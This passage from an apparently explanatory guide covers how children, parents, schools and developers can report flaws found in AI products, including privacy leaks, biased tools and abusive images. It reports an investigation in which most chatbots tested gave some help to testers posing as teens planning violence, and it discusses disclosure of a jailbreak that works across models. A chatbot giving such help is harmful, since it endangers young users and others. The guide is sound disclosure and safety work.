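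A cautious school can avoid live products. Morales-Navarro (2024) and three colleagues had 13 teenagers build their own machine-learning applications and audit each other's. After two weeks, all 13 could identify biases and suggest what in the data or design might have caused them. *Demystifying AI/ML* (Esalomi, Servat and colleagues, 2025) describes another workshop, in which 16 teenagers built small language models. Projects like these won't reveal flaws in TikTok or ChatGPT, but no company can close an account over them, and teachers can choose the data.

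### Steps for a young finder

Most young people will find flaws outside such lessons. The University of Twente's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure policy for research* (2023) is a useful model, although it covers university students. Students who discover a vulnerability during their research tell their teacher or supervisor, who then becomes responsible for disclosing it.

The steps below extend that idea to schoolchildren. They combine existing disclosure rules with judgments about what a child can manage, and they are not an official standard.

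1. Stop. Don't ask another question, scroll further or open another page.
2. Record the minimum. Write down the product, the time and a few words about what happened.
3. Don't repeat it or share it, even to show a friend.
4. Tell a responsible adult the same day.
5. Choose the route together. Emergency help comes first if someone is in danger. Otherwise, report to whoever can act fastest, usually the school or the company that runs the product.
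6. Let the adult submit the report in the adult's own name, saying that a young person found the flaw.
7. Agree on credit and anonymity before anyone publishes anything.
8. Follow up. The adult puts the reminder dates in a calendar and tells the young person what has happened, even if the answer is "nothing yet".

Common Sense's *Responsible Disclosure*, part of a guide to testing educational software, gives adults similar advice about when to stop. It tells testers that their job is done once they find a data leak, so a child who stops on finding one is doing what a good professional would do.

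The ban on repeating has an exception for plainly harmless mistakes, such as the study assistant's invented rule about late essays. A child who isn't sure that repeating something is harmless should not repeat it.

Credit should work differently for children too. Education Services Australia, which develops services for schools, names finders unless they ask it not to. That is a sensible default for professionals, but a child's name can stay in search results for decades, next to a story about hacking. Minors should be anonymous by default and receive a private letter describing what they did. The US Department of Education already gives finders a certificate of recognition, which a pupil could show to a college without her name appearing online.

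A 16-year-old may reasonably want her name published. An adult should explain the risks and then take her wishes seriously, since it was her work. The adult shouldn't accept the credit or spend the reward without asking her.

### A pupil sees another child's chat

Suppose a 12-year-old opens a homework site in class and finds another child's conversation about problems at home. She stops reading, moves away from the screen and notes the time. She doesn't take a screenshot, because that would put a second copy of the private conversation on her phone. Then she tells her teacher quietly, without reading any of it aloud.

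The teacher shouldn't ask the rest of the class to see whether it happens to them. She tells the person responsible for privacy at the school, who writes to the company that runs the site:

> At 10:25 today, one of our pupils opened her saved chats and saw a conversation that appears to belong to another child. She closed it and kept no copy. Please check your logs, and switch off saved chats until you know the cause. We have told pupils to stop using the site for now.

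In the European Union, the school may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning about the leak, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The school also decides how to tell the other child's family. The finder shouldn't have to do this, especially if she knows the child.

She will probably want to talk about what she saw, and may need to if it was upsetting. The teacher can ask her not to tell classmates but should make clear that she may talk to her parents or a counselor. The school should also tell her if the company finds that her own chats were exposed.

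### A 15-year-old gets dangerous instructions

A teenager doesn't need special skill to get a dangerous answer from a chatbot. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* describes an investigation that CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate published in March 2026. The investigators posed as 13-year-olds planning violent attacks and collected 720 responses from ten chatbots across 18 scenarios. Eight of the ten gave some assistance. The ten tested included ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Snapchat's My AI, according to NDTV's *Major AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan School Shootings, Bombings*. The companies may have changed their chatbots since, but an adult has no reason to assume that a 15-year-old who reports a dangerous answer is making it up.

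Suppose the boy asked about explosives after watching a film, and the chatbot gave him instructions. His mother should first find out whether he or anyone else is in danger. If he had been thinking of hurting himself or someone else, he needs a doctor, a crisis service or the police, and she can report the chatbot's answer to the company later.

If he was only curious, he should leave the conversation where it is and not copy it. Keeping the text could get him into trouble. In Britain, for example, it is an offense to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. His mother can write to the developer without including any of it:

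> On 3 November at about 19:20, your chatbot gave my 15-year-old son what looked like detailed instructions for making an explosive. His account shows his real age. He has not repeated the question. Please tell me how you can find the conversation without us copying it.

His age is worth mentioning because a developer may apply stricter rules to teenagers' accounts, and those rules may have failed.

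If the company never replies, his mother can say publicly that its chatbot gave a teenager dangerous instructions, but she should leave out the question, the answer and her son's name. She should also not punish him for telling her, or he may say nothing next time.

### An undergraduate finds a jailbreak that works on several models

A 20-year-old undergraduate finds a jailbreak that works on three companies' chatbots. She can sign contracts and send reports herself. But if she found it during research at the University of Twente, she would tell her supervisor, who would run the disclosure. The university strongly advises supervisors to ask its ethics committee for support when a flaw affects several companies, and the committee can help them contact the national cybersecurity center. If she found it outside her studies, on her own computer at home, the university's policy would not apply,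 but she could still ask the supervisor for advice.

She has already tested three models, which is enough to show that the problem isn't confined to one, so she should leave further tests to the developers and a coordinator.

The undergraduate can find the right addresses in FLARE-AI, where Longpre and colleagues list 15 reporting systems and explain when to use each. She can write one report there, but should check that each company has received it. Sending it to all three on the same day prevents one company from fixing the problem while the others' users remain exposed. She should also tell CERT/CC. Before accepting any confidentiality terms, she should check that they would not stop her from warning the other companies.

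The University of Twente tells researchers to propose a publication date, say that they are willing to negotiate it, and send reminders after 21 and 60 days. It gives 90 days as an example deadline. If the jailbreak produces seriously dangerous answers, three weeks is a long time to wait before a first reminder, so she or her supervisor should write again within a few days and ask the coordinator to help.

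A student's dissertation may be due before the companies have fixed the flaw. She can describe the effect in the public version and give the examiners the method confidentially, if the university's rules allow it. The public version should leave out the working prompt, and so should the confidential one unless an examiner needs it. She and her supervisor should also agree in writing who will be an author of any paper, because the person who sends the disclosure emails can easily end up with the credit.

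### Sexual images of minors

If the finding is a sexual image of a child, including one made by AI, the finder should close it and tell an adult without recording it or describing it in detail. The laws on such images also apply to the adult, who shouldn't ask to see the image, photograph it or forward it to a colleague. If a child is in immediate danger, the adult should call the police.

Several official or officially recognized services take these reports:

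- in the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, through its CyberTipline
- in Britain, the Internet Watch Foundation
- in Belgium, Child Focus
- in Canada, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection
- elsewhere, the national hotline listed by INHOPE, an international network of hotlines

Young people can get help removing images of themselves. Under-18s in Britain can use Report Remove, run by Childline and the Internet Watch Foundation. The US center's Take It Down service creates a digital fingerprint of an image on the user's device, so the user doesn't have to upload the image. Participating companies can then use the fingerprint to find and remove copies.

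When classmates have used an app to make such an image, the school has a child-protection case. The school shouldn't begin by asking whether the pupil who reported it was allowed to have a phone in class. The AI company still needs to know that its product can make these images, but the police or hotline can advise on what to tell it.

### What schools and companies should provide

Young finders can follow these steps only if someone will accept their reports. Schools, the companies that supply their AI products and the model developers should each adopt a rule against punishing people who report in good faith, name a contact, provide a form that doesn't require a bounty platform account, and reply in language a young person can understand.

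Network for Learning, a company that provides internet services to New Zealand schools, comes close to a rule against punishment. In N4L's *Responsible Disclosure Standard* (2024), it promises neither to take legal action against people who follow its guidelines nor to suspend their access to its services. By contrast, West Valley School District's *Security Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, from Washington state, promises only not to take legal action. It doesn't mention school discipline, which a pupil is much more likely to face than a lawsuit. A school could close that gap in a few sentences:

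> We will not punish you for finding a problem by accident and telling us soon afterwards. We will not punish you for a small mistake you made along the way if you tell us about that too. We may still act if you copied other people's information, damaged something or carried on after we asked you to stop.

Some pupils will claim good faith only after a teacher catches them. The school can check how much the pupil accessed and when they first told someone. If the school is lenient in unclear cases, it may let a mischievous pupil off lightly, but punishing an honest report would discourage other pupils from reporting flaws.

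Pupils also need to know what they may test. West Valley bans all active testing, partly because outside companies run many of its systems. Stile, an education company, permits some kinds of security testing by default and considers this critical to its security. Both positions are reasonable, since a company can authorize tests of its own product more easily than a district can authorize tests of someone else's. But a pupil who uses both kinds of system could easily confuse the rules, so teachers should treat testing as forbidden unless they have told pupils otherwise.

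A small school can't employ a security specialist to be the named contact. Dutch schools don't have to, because School-CERT, run by the education organization Kennisnet, takes reports about the systems of primary and secondary schools and their suppliers. It accepts pseudonyms and promises an assessment within five working days, with an expected date for the fix. Other countries should copy this, because one trained team can serve thousands of schools and doesn't discipline pupils.

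The US Department of Education accepts reports from people "of any age", anonymously if they wish, but only about its own systems. A pupil can't use this route to report a flaw in her school's chatbot.

CodeAI's policy is a useful example of reporting without a platform account, partly because CodeAI has paused its paid bounty on Bugcrowd. It asks everyone, including the general public, to email new reports, and it sets no minimum age. A pupil who reports this way isn't paid but doesn't have to accept Bugcrowd's terms. CodeAI offers a safe harbor, tells finders to stop as soon as they see user data, and invites questions from anyone unsure about a test.

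The policy still suits professionals better than pupils. It refers to "anti-circumvention laws" and doesn't explain how a parent can report for a child. It covers security and privacy but doesn't mention wrong or harmful answers from an AI tutor. CodeAI writes lessons for children, so it could easily add a half-page version for them.

| Organization | How to report | Promised reply | When the finder may publish |
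|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAI | Email | No fixed time | After at least 180 days |
| Kennisnet | Email, under a pseudonym if preferred | Within five working days | After the fix |
| US Department of Education | Online form, anonymously if preferred | Acknowledgment within three business days | 90 days after acknowledgment |
| West Valley School District | Email | No fixed time | Only with written permission |

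The reply matters because a young finder who hears nothing may go back to see whether the flaw is still there, as the Dawson College student did. NCSC's *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, advises organizations to tell finders that they are managing the issue, so that finders know they need do nothing more. For a 12-year-old, this could read:

> Thank you for telling us. You did the right thing. We have switched off saved chats while we look for the cause. You don't need to do anything else, so please don't test it again. We will tell your teacher by Friday what we found.

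Developers should let an adult report a flaw for a child without giving the child's name, keep the child's account open while they investigate, and give schools' suppliers a quick way to pass reports on. They should not ask a minor to sign an NDA in return for reading a report. These measures will bring in some mistaken reports, but a teacher or a body like School-CERT can filter out many of them before they reach the developer.

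### When the school is at fault

Sometimes the school has caused the flaw. It may have connected pupils' records to a chatbot without restricting access, or kept using an essay-marking tool after a parent showed that it was biased. A pupil's report may then embarrass the adults who receive it, and they can also punish the pupil.

She needs a way to report the flaw without going through them. Her parents can write to the school's governing board or district, the company that supplies the product and, if personal data is involved, the data protection authority. They should keep a dated copy of the report outside her school account, which the school can close. If the school wants to discipline her over the report, someone outside the school should check whether the flaw was real and then decide.

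West Valley's ban on publishing without written permission has no time limit, so families could remain uninformed for as long as the district chose not to answer. Schools should accept the same kind of deadline as companies, with an earlier private warning to the affected families.

American law gives some protection to public school pupils who speak out. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled for a girl whose school had punished her for a vulgar post she made off campus. But it said that schools may still have an interest in regulating off-campus breaches of school security devices, including material kept on school computers. A pupil who says that the school's chatbot marks her dialect unfairly is therefore in a much stronger position than one who posts instructions for opening its records.

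Public criticism may be the right response when the flaw is a decision that nobody could exploit. In 2020, British teenagers protested against an algorithm for awarding exam grades. According to Solyst and colleagues, it disproportionately penalized students from lower-income families. The government stopped using it. An embargo would have protected no one, and students could have lost university places while they waited.
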